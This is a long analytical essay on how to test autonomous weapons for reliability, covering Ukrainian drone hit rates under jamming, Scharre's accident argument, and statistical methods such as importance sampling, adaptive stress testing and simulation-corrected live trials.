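The war in Ukraine shows how quickly countermeasures can lower a weapon's hit rate. Both sides use small drones that pilots steer into targets by radio, and each jams the other's radio links. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that, mainly because of jamming, the hit rate of most units had fallen to 30–50%, and to as little as 10% for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

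If a pilot hits 80% of targets when the link works and none when it doesn't, a hit rate of 30–50% means that jamming defeats roughly 40–60% of flights. Euromaidan Press' summary of *Forbes* gives a similar figure, with jamming bringing down at least half of these drones before they reach their targets.

Jamming gave both armies a reason to use terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. If a person picked the target, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but its software faces many of the same countermeasures.

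*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts drones' success rate at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It also reports that with autonomous navigation, units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is roughly consistent with those rates. But success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and some of the interviewees make the equipment.

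These early results also came before the technology was common. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with AI guidance made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases at the time, and that Ukraine wanted to raise this to at least half in 2025. Russia had much less reason to develop countermeasures when so few drones had AI guidance than it would if half of them did.

Developers claimed a hit rate of 80%, but a drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard called his unit's field tests of the software "quite inconclusive", according to Euromaidan Press. The software could lock onto a target only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which an opponent can often prevent. According to CSIS, recognition software can see through some camouflage and decoys that fool people, but it needs constant new data as opponents refine their methods.

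By 2026, Ukraine was using the technology on a much larger scale. According to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, it spread among short-range drones in 2025 and among mid-range drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months to strike targets inside Russia, most of them with AI guidance. This is evidence that Ukraine finds the weapon useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the launched drones hit their targets.

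New equipment can also replace one weakness with another. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes some Ukrainian drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures. Jamming those signals no longer stops these drones, but their navigation now depends on the ground still resembling the pictures.

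Other units avoided the radio link by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio signal to jam. In *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, Vivdych (2026) reports that these rose from about 20% to 70% of the drones used by the National Guard. A shift like this can raise a force's average hit rate even if no type of drone has improved.

A hit rate from Ukraine means little without a date, a type of drone and some account of what the other side was doing. It also can't be used as a wrongful engagement rate, because an 80% hit rate doesn't show what, if anything, the other 20% of drones struck.

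### Scharre on accidents that nobody can foresee

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that testing can make accidents with autonomous weapons rarer but can't eliminate them. He assumes the weapon works properly in most conditions, so his argument doesn't depend on low average reliability.

He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, small failures can combine in more ways than anyone can list beforehand. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, operators have little time to work out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several valves and indicators failed in the first 13 seconds, and operators took more than two hours to discover that one valve had stuck open.

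War adds an opponent who wants the system to fail. Scharre lists hacking, false signals and the exploitation of predictable behaviour among the risks. He also includes unplanned interactions between the two sides' machines, which neither side can test because neither will share its software. His closest civilian comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but war has no equivalent safeguard.

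Scharre also argues that even very unlikely failures become almost inevitable with enough use. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each exposure, the chance that it happens at least once is 63% over a million exposures and 95% over three million. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion.

This part of the argument is correct, but it applies to any weapon that sometimes fails, including a rifle. An army can't use it to predict whether there will be one accident a year or a thousand. The part about opponents matters more for the estimate, because an opponent who finds an unforeseen failure can make it happen often.

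Patriot, Scharre's main military example, only partly fits his argument. He concedes that better design and training could have prevented some of the failures behind the loss of the Tornado. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in four military cases, traces the Patriot's failures to choices made during development and to a disconnect between the army's users and its software contractors. If that is right, a better development process could have prevented accidents that look inevitable in hindsight.

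The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory better. In Scharre's account, the battery picked up a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator brought the system to readiness without realising that this would make it fire, and investigators never established why the interceptor hit the jet. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command gave a simpler explanation, finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

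Scharre worries most about how long a failure continues. Patriot crews could stop firing once they realised something was wrong, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

### Crews and conventional weapons face the same opponent

Human crews and conventional weapons also have accidents, and opponents adapt to them too. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, accepts that testing is never complete, because adversaries will keep looking for weaknesses, but sees this as a reason to test well and fix what testers find. He gives the example of six American F-22 fighters that lost navigation and parts of their communication and fuel systems when they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The planes had pilots and no enemy was involved, but the software couldn't handle the crossing.

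The accuracy of Russian guided bombs, a conventional weapon, has both risen and fallen. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua compared bomb craters on satellite images. In one area in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, about 1.3 times as many as random bombing would produce. In another area in May–July 2026, there were between nearly 2 and 3.5 times as many as random bombing would produce.

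The journalists credit antennas that resist jamming. They also saw accuracy fall slightly between May and July, which they think may reflect Ukrainian adaptation. They don't know what the bombs were aimed at, and they compared two parts of the front, so the ratios are only a rough measure of accuracy.

An army choosing between a robot and a crew therefore needs to know how much the same countermeasure would reduce each one's performance, and how quickly each would recover. Countermeasures don't always hurt autonomous systems more. Jamming in Ukraine badly reduced the performance of piloted drones, and software restored much of what they had lost. But a tank crew sees its targets and fires its gun without a radio link, so jamming would not give the search robot that advantage over a crew.

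A human crew may handle countermeasures that confuse target recognition better than a robot does. People can notice that a scene makes no sense and hold their fire. A trick that fools one robot is likely to fool every copy until developers change the software.

Autonomous weapons could recover faster than human crews when opponents adapt or conditions change, since an army can send one update to the whole fleet but has to retrain crews one by one. The update still needs testing, but retraining can fail too. Hawley reports that when the US Army tested new Patriot software a few years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews still hadn't met their training objectives, and friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent".

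## Choosing tests and searching for rare failures

An enemy who adapts keeps adding conditions in which the search robot might fail, and testers can't try them all. If twenty factors matter, such as light, smoke, distance and type of vehicle, and each has four levels, there are 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At a minute per simulated encounter, a thousand computers would take about 2,000 years to run each combination once. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of them, and some ways of choosing which to run are good for finding failures but useless for estimating how often they will happen.

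### Covering every pair

Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of levels.

| Test | Light | Air | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Armoured vehicle |
| 2 | Day | Smoke | Ambulance |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Ambulance |
| 4 | Night | Smoke | Armoured vehicle |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. A robot that attacks ambulances whenever there is smoke fails test 2, and one that misses targets in smoke at night fails test 4. But a robot that attacks ambulances only in smoke at night passes all four tests.

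Engineers call such a set a covering array. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors with four levels each have 3,040 pairs of levels, but each test includes 190 of them, and 32 tests can include them all. One way to build the 32 starts from a standard table of 16 tests that covers every pair of levels for five factors, with one column per factor. The tester assigns each of the twenty factors one column for the first 16 tests and one for the last 16, so that any two factors have different columns in at least one half. All 16 combinations of their levels appear in that half.

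Those 32 tests contain at most half of the three-way combinations, so they can easily miss a fault that needs three particular levels at once. Covering every three-way combination takes more tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) explains that the array keeps growing as it covers combinations of more factors, until it contains every possible test. The paper therefore treats covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random sampling.

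Testers can also check which combinations of conditions appear in a collection of images. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set. Checking coverage would reveal, for example, that a collection has no images of ambulances in snow. Testers first have to divide continuous quantities such as distance into a few levels, so they can miss a failure at 450 metres if they test only at 400 and 500.

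Coverage doesn't give a failure rate, because it counts every combination equally, however often soldiers will encounter it. If the robot fails one of the 32 tests, that 3% doesn't estimate how often it will fail in use, since the failed combination could occur half the time or never. Passing all 32 tests doesn't establish much either, since even 32 passes in trials drawn at random from actual use would support a reliability of only about 91%.

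Testers can also choose cases by difficulty. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for automated cars similar to a driving test. For each skill, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, testers run more cases where the danger is greater. A car that avoids every collision earns a certificate with a stated confidence. That confidence depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will pass similar ones, and the paper's worked example sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This is hard to justify for a learned component, which may still fail at four o'clock after performing well at noon and at dusk.

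In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed on 6 of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing, it had a collision in 79% of cases. The rate would be lower on a real street, because the test deliberately had pedestrians step out at difficult moments, and most people don't cross that way.

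### The cost of random simulation

To estimate a failure rate directly, testers draw encounters in the proportions they expect in use, run n of them and divide the number of failures by n. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is very nearly

1/√(np).

To estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%, testers need np = 100, which means running enough encounters to see about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in a million encounters, that takes 100 million runs. The thousand computers would need 69 days to finish them, and another 69 days after every software update.

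The proportion of runs held under each set of conditions matters as much as the number of runs. The Department of Defense recommends automatic domain randomisation, in which software varies the weather, terrain, sensor noise and other conditions within ranges that testers set. This produces many different encounters with little effort. But if testers let smoke vary evenly from none to impenetrable, thick smoke will be far more common in the simulation than in most battles, and the share of runs that fail will reflect the testers' settings rather than battlefield conditions.

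### Importance sampling

When a reliable robot is tested in random simulations, nearly all the computing time goes to encounters it handles easily. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then reweights the results to correct for this.

Suppose thick smoke occurs in 1% of encounters, and the robot makes a wrongful engagement in 1% of those and never in clear air. Its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and testers would need a million runs of random simulation to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. So they put smoke in half of their runs and weight each run by the true probability of its situation divided by the probability they sampled it with.

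| | Smoke | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters in use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of simulated runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Runs, out of 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures, on average | 100 | 0 |
| Failures × weight | 2 | 0 |

After weighting, the 100 failures in 20,000 runs count as two, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The unweighted rate, 100 in 20,000, would be fifty times too high. The estimate is still based on about 100 failures, so its relative standard error is still about 10%, but it took a fiftieth of the runs that ordinary random sampling would need.

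In general, if P(x) is the true probability of situation x and q(x) is the probability with which testers sample it, the estimate is

(1/n) × sum over runs of [P(x)/q(x)] × F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. Testers see each situation q/P times as often as they should and count it P/q times as heavily, so the two changes cancel out on average. They don't cancel for a situation that testers never sample, because no weight can restore a failure that never appears.

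An error in the weights causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If smoke turns out to occur in 5% of encounters, each smoky run should have had a weight of 0.1, and the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. The testers would have reported 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, which doesn't account for the error in the weights.

Correct weights can still give a bad estimate if testers overlook a weakness. Suppose the robot also fails half the time when low sun shines on a wet road, which happens in 1 encounter in 1,000. Its true failure rate is then 6 in 10,000. Testers who don't suspect a problem let this situation appear in only 1 run in 100,000. About nine times out of ten, their 20,000 runs will miss this kind of failure, and they will report a rate of about 1 in 10,000, a sixth of the true rate. Otherwise they will usually see one such failure, with a weight of 100, and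 report about 51 in 10,000, more than eight times the true rate. The estimates from many such studies would average out to the true rate, but an army normally pays for only one study.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy: sampling around the most likely scenario in every dangerous region. This requires testers to know where all the regions are. Adaptive methods try to locate them by moving samples towards failures as they find them. One such method, in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), accurately estimated probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples. But *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates from a widely used adaptive method become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, as they do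 for a robot that has trouble in both smoke and low sun.

There are also formulas for how far a weighted estimate is likely to stray after a limited number of runs, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a guarantee. The guarantee limits the sampling error, but not the error that results if smoke is five times as common as testers assumed.

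Longer encounters make the weights harder to control. If a simulation changes what other vehicles do at every moment, testers must multiply the weights for all those moments. If each of 100 weights is 5% too high, the product is about 130 times too high. Even with exact weights, the products can vary so much that a handful of runs dominates the average. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic for this reason.

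### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty for cars. Their simulated traffic drives naturally nearly all the time. Only at selected moments does a vehicle make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that the researchers adjust by training. Every other moment has a weight of 1, so the product stays manageable.

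The team trained the traffic by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare. In one experiment, the team discarded the 99.3% of moments when no crash was near, and the program began to learn.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the team needed 190 million runs of 400 metres each to estimate a car's crash rate to a set precision in natural traffic. With the trained traffic, they needed about 91,000 runs on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 1 run in 310 in the trained traffic and 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed. This is strong evidence that the method works, because the team checked it against 234 million runs in natural traffic.

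They also trained a version of the traffic with a simpler method, in which the reward was no longer tied to the precision of the estimate. The car crashed more often as training went on, but the weighted estimate of its crash rate came out too low, which shows that a test that produces more failures does not necessarily measure the failure rate better.

The 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the *Nature* study, extend the method to a whole simulated town. Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. After weighting, the researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Accelerated testing adds little for a car that crashes every 330 miles, because random simulation would find its crashes too, but it becomes more useful as the car improves and crashes become rarer.

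The runs also exposed specific faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

To get the weights right, Liu and colleagues started from recordings of human driving, then adjusted how often simulated drivers made mistakes until the crashes resembled real ones. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because the team tuned the simulation to crash records.

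The study also did not test recognition, the part of the system that matters most for a weapon, because the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian. A similar test of the search robot would show only how it manoeuvres around an ambulance that has already been identified for it.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Testers who want to fix a robot may care more about how it fails than how often. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure.

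At each moment of a simulated encounter, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in where the robot thinks a vehicle is. The program loses points for choosing unlikely disturbances and for ending the encounter without a failure, and it loses more the further the robot was from failing. Over many encounters, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

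Suppose three small position errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, make the robot fail. If the errors are independent, that sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A single huge error, with a probability of 1 in a million, causes the same failure. The program gets a higher score for finding the three small errors, which are also the ones an engineer should fix first.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues tried the method on commercial planning software for self-driving trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of a truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. They compared choosing the errors at random with two search methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling. Diffusion-based sampling starts with random runs, keeps the 30% that came closest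 to a collision, trains a generator to produce more like them, and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Share that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% measures how well the search program had learned to cause collisions. None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 random runs come closest to measuring it, but they show only that it is probably below about 0.15% if the errors in the simulation are realistic.

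Adaptive stress testing took little compute but kept finding variations on one pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied collisions, caused by much more probable errors. It produced only nine collisions in the 300 runs, and in four of those the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. An engineer would learn more from the other five, which Warner and colleagues attribute to the planner.

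Which failure is "most likely" also depends on what the simulation treats as likely. The team used a simple formula as an upper limit for the position errors because measuring a real sensor's errors is expensive. The formula scores each moment's error separately, so it treats a long run of errors to the left as extremely improbable, even though a camera knocked out of line produces such a run.

The search program needs careful tuning too. Raising its learning rate cut the share of training runs that ended in a collision from 96% to 3%. The definition that Sitorus and colleagues adopt lets testers call a system safe if a limited search finds no failure, but the search may have found none because the program was poorly tuned.

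Sitorus and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a ship's collision-avoidance system, with a search program that steered several other ships towards that ship. The program remained effective when they switched to another version of the collision-avoidance system. Testers could therefore reuse a search program after a software update, which takes much less work than starting again, although a program trained on the old version may miss weaknesses that only the new version has.

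### Searching for the edge of good performance

Boundary search looks for the conditions in which success turns into failure. Suppose the robot recognises ambulances in light smoke when they are close but not when they are a kilometre away. Testers try 500 metres. If it succeeds there, they try 750, and if it fails, they try 250. Each run halves the range left to search, so ten runs locate the boundary to within a metre if the robot behaves consistently and there is only one boundary.

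Halving no longer works when there are many factors. *Determining performance of autonomy decision-making engines*, a patent, describes a common solution. A computer fits a simple model to the results so far, uses it to predict where performance changes, and runs new simulations there. It then groups the results by how well the machine performed and ranks the tests by their distance from a boundary where performance changes, so engineers can choose which to repeat in the field.

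This method already has a military use. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes its use on underwater vehicles, which must make decisions with uncertain sensors in changing water. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation, reports that US naval test facilities use the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a program of this kind, to find conditions that trigger faults in such vehicles' safety behaviour. Testers then ran cases from the simulation on a real vehicle at the navy's Keyport site.

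Testers can't calculate a failure rate from a boundary alone. If the robot fails beyond 600 metres, they also need to know how many ambulances it will encounter beyond that distance.

| Method | What it is good for | Does it measure a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array | Failures that need only a few conditions at once | No |
| Random simulation | Common failures | Yes, but slowly if failures are rare |
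| Importance sampling | Rare failures in known dangerous situations | Yes, if the weights are right |
| Adaptive stress testing | The most likely paths to failure | No |
| Boundary search | Conditions where success turns into failure | Only when combined with an operational profile |

The methods work better together. Testers can use adaptive stress testing and boundary search to find dangerous regions, then use importance sampling to estimate how much each region adds to the failure rate. This makes testers less likely to overlook a dangerous condition such as low sun on a wet road.

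### Searching for failures in a future war

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, so it would also miss the unmodelled glare of low sun on smoke. The Department of Defense therefore lists sufficiently representative models as a requirement for boundary search. Search programs can also find failures that exist only in the simulator, because they can receive the same reward for triggering a mistake in its physics as for finding a fault in the robot. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), field tests of small drones reproduced four of six faults that a search had found in simulation.

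Work on testing for enemy interference is at an early stage. *White paper* (2026), which discusses how to transfer civilian research to defence, argues that automated search could expose failures in a drone's navigation or target identification before deployment. But the testing it describes has so far covered faults and unusual situations without an enemy, and the paper lists jamming, false signals and loss of sensors as next steps.

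Even with a perfect simulator, importance sampling needs weights from the operational profile, and nobody has one for a future war. Testers can postpone guessing the profile by reporting a failure rate for each situation, which a commander can reweight when the forecast changes. In the smoke example, the overall failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250 if smoke occurs in 40% of encounters instead of 1%. Such reweighting is practical for a few broad conditions, but not for a trillion combinations of conditions.

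An enemy also undermines the idea of a most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing favours disturbances that are common in the simulation's model of ordinary conditions. If an opponent can produce a rare disturbance at will, the search will rank one of the robot's worst weaknesses near the bottom. Testers could score disturbances by how much effort an opponent would need to produce them, but setting those scores would require good intelligence about his equipment and tactics.

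## Correcting simulated results with live trials

Random simulation and importance sampling measure how often the search robot fails in a simulator. To find out how far that rate is from the real failure rate, testers can also simulate each live trial. The average difference between the live and simulated results in each pair estimates the simulator's error, and testers can add it to the failure rate from a much larger set of simulated encounters.

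Suppose testers run 200 trials on a range, each with one surrogate target, and log the target's position, the light and the robot's route. They then recreate each trial in the simulator and run the robot's software in it.

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed live | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found live | 2 | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The robot missed 15% of the targets on the range but only 11% of the same targets in simulation, so the simulated miss rate was four percentage points too low. In 10,000 further simulated encounters, the robot missed 10%. Adding the four points gives a corrected estimate of 14%.

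The live trials alone would have given a miss rate of 15%. The corrected figure is lower because the 200 situations on the range were slightly harder than average. In simulation, the robot missed 11% of those targets, compared with 10% in the large set. The simulator was wrong about how often the robot misses, but it predicted fairly well which targets are hard to find, so testers can use it to correct for an unrepresentative sample of live trials.

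### The estimator and its variance

Write Y for the result of a live trial (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) and f for the simulated result of the same encounter. With n pairs and N further simulated encounters, the estimate is

(1/N) × sum of f over the further encounters + (1/n) × sum of (Y − f) over the pairs.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If testers draw the pairs and the further encounters from the same mix of situations, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. Its variance is

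Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

Extra simulated runs shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair, and only more live trials or a better simulator can reduce it. In the example, the correction lowers the standard error from 2.5 percentage points with live trials alone to 1.7, so the 200 live trials give the same precision as about 420 would without it.

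A simulator whose results have nothing to do with the live ones makes this estimate worse, because subtracting f only adds noise. The method of control variates avoids the problem by multiplying every simulated result by a number β. If the simulator is useless, the best β is 0 and testers ignore it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance with the best β as

(1/n) × [1 − (N/(N + n)) × ρ²] × Var(Y),

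where ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results. When N is much larger than n, this is close to (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n, so n live trials are worth n/(1 − ρ²) unaided ones.

| Correlation between paired results | What 100 live trials are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

A mediocre simulator saves few live trials, and most of the benefit comes when the correlation between simulated and live results is above about 0.9. In the example with 200 targets, the correlation is about 0.75.

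A simulator that makes every encounter harder by the same amount can be badly biased and still correlate well with real results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, describes Ctrl-World, a learned model that predicts the outcome of a robot's actions. The model matched real results on whether robots followed instructions but underestimated how often they completed their tasks, because it modeled contact and motion inaccurately. Paired trials can remove an average error like this, and the survey recommends checking all such predictors against paired real outcomes.

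### How much live testing the correction saves

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimated how close a car came to other vehicles on average as it drove through intersections. They used recordings of 138 real drives, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction cut the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. At that correlation, the main limit on precision was the number of simulated drives. With unlimited simulated drives, the estimate would have been as precise as one from more than 13,000 real drives alone.

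Their simulator had the unusual advantage of reconstructing each scene from the recording of the real drive. The same team got almost no benefit from a conventional simulation of a four-legged robot. In 200 paired tests of how well the robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the correction reduced the variance by about 0.3%. The team then trained a small program to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the pairs, so the variance was only about 6% lower than with live tests alone.

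*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. The researchers made digital copies of about 120 objects and used 60 paired objects at a time. With one control program, the correlation between simulated and live results averaged 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects reduced the number of live trials needed by about a quarter. With another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth.

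The variance formula predicts a saving of nearly half at a correlation of 0.72. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they used confidence intervals that remain valid for any number of trials. They warn that the usual intervals for control variates can be too narrow, because testers estimate the variance from the same few pairs. In a check where one simulator stood in for reality, those intervals contained the true value less often as the team added simulated runs. An army that used them could therefore become overconfident by running more simulations.

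Matching live trials closely with simulated ones also takes work. The same starting position can lead to different results on different attempts, so the team averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a two-centimetre square around each real starting point. For a weapon, testers would have to record the sun, the dust and the position of every vehicle well enough to recreate them in simulation.

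### When the robot rarely fails

In one of the robot-arm experiments, the correlation between simulated and live results was about −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of live trials needed. The arm started from positions where it succeeded with most objects, so there was little variation in performance to predict. This is discouraging for weapons testing, since a weapon fit for use should succeed nearly every time.

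Suppose the search robot makes a wrongful engagement in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. A set of 100 live trials will contain no wrongful engagements about 90% of the time. If the robot also makes none in the simulated copies of those trials, the live and simulated results all match, so the correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The testers then report the simulator's figure unchanged, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

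To be safe, testers would have to show that the robot rarely fails live when it passes in simulation. As with the unmodelled glare, this takes at least as many live trials without a failure as testing the claim without a simulator. The correction helps estimate a miss rate of 14%, but it can't replace the thousands of trials needed to show that wrongful engagements are very rare.

Testers can learn more from each trial by recording how close the robot came to failing. For example, when the robot observes an ambulance, its software produces a score for "armoured vehicle", and the robot fires only if the score exceeds a threshold. These scores vary between ambulances even if the robot never fires, so 100 pairs of live and simulated trials can reveal that live scores run higher. Luo and colleagues used measures of this kind, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, but they estimated only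 averages and acknowledge that an average may not capture safety-critical cases. A wrongful engagement depends on the few highest scores, which the simulator could get wrong even if its average score is accurate.

### Bounding the gap instead of averaging it

An average correction can hide large errors in opposite directions. Some researchers therefore look for an upper limit, valid in every situation, on the gap between simulated and live results, or for a way to approve software that doesn't depend on that gap.

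Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, take the first approach. They start with a few equations for a small wheeled robot, which predict its position and heading a hundredth of a second later, and a detailed simulator that includes random noise. For many combinations of position, heading and command, they compare the equations' prediction with the average of 1,000 simulator runs. They then fit a function γ that limits the difference:

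|average next state in the simulator − next state in the equations| ≤ γ(state, command).

The function includes a margin for states between the tested ones and for the limited number of runs. The calculation assumes known limits on the simulator's noise and on how sharply behaviour can change between neighbouring states, both of which the team estimated from data. For the wheeled robot, the bound holds with a probability of about 96%.

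Engineers can then design steering software that reaches its goal even if every step is off by as much as γ. From one starting point, the robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with an earlier method that ignored the simulator's randomness, and in none with the new method. The guarantee covers only the average path, so this result is better than what was guaranteed. In a second experiment, software designed the same way kept a simulated pendulum within its limits on average, with a guarantee of about 94%.

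Despite the title, Sangeerth and colleagues bound the gap between the equations and the simulator. They assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap between those two to future work. The method would also be hard to extend to a weapon's cameras, because a single image contains millions of numbers. Covering three variables at ten levels each takes 1,000 test points, and covering ten variables takes 10 billion.

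*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) takes the second approach with a method called Dejavu. The method requires a control program that already works safely in the real environment, recordings of that program in action, a new program trained in simulation, and a limit on average harm, such as time spent in hazardous areas.

Dejavu tests the new program on the old one's recordings. If the old program turned left in a given situation with probability 0.2 and the new one would do so with probability 0.3, that turn gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Multiplying the weights along each recording gives the recording's overall weight, and the weighted average of harm across recordings estimates the average harm the new program would have caused. This method is called importance sampling. Engineers deploy the new program only if an upper confidence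 bound on that harm is below the limit. They can check the bound as often as they like while recordings accumulate.

The guarantee covers an unlimited series of updates. Engineers choose a total probability of ever deploying an unsafe program and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of this probability, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and these fractions add up to one. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but programs trained in it may need more recordings to pass, or may never pass.

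Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot navigating around hazards and a small grid with icy squares. Each task had a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and another that stood in for reality. They allowed a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe program, and Dejavu stayed within that limit on all three tasks, with 20 training runs per task. It also improved performance more than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment performed best but frequently exceeded the 10% limit.

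Estimating a new program's reliability from an old robot's recordings requires conditions that are hard for a weapon to meet. The old robot must be safe and have a long record in the real environment, and that environment must stay the same, but an adapting enemy will change it. The new program also can't differ too much from the old one. If the old robot never fired at half-hidden vehicles, its recordings contain no evidence about what happens when the new one does.

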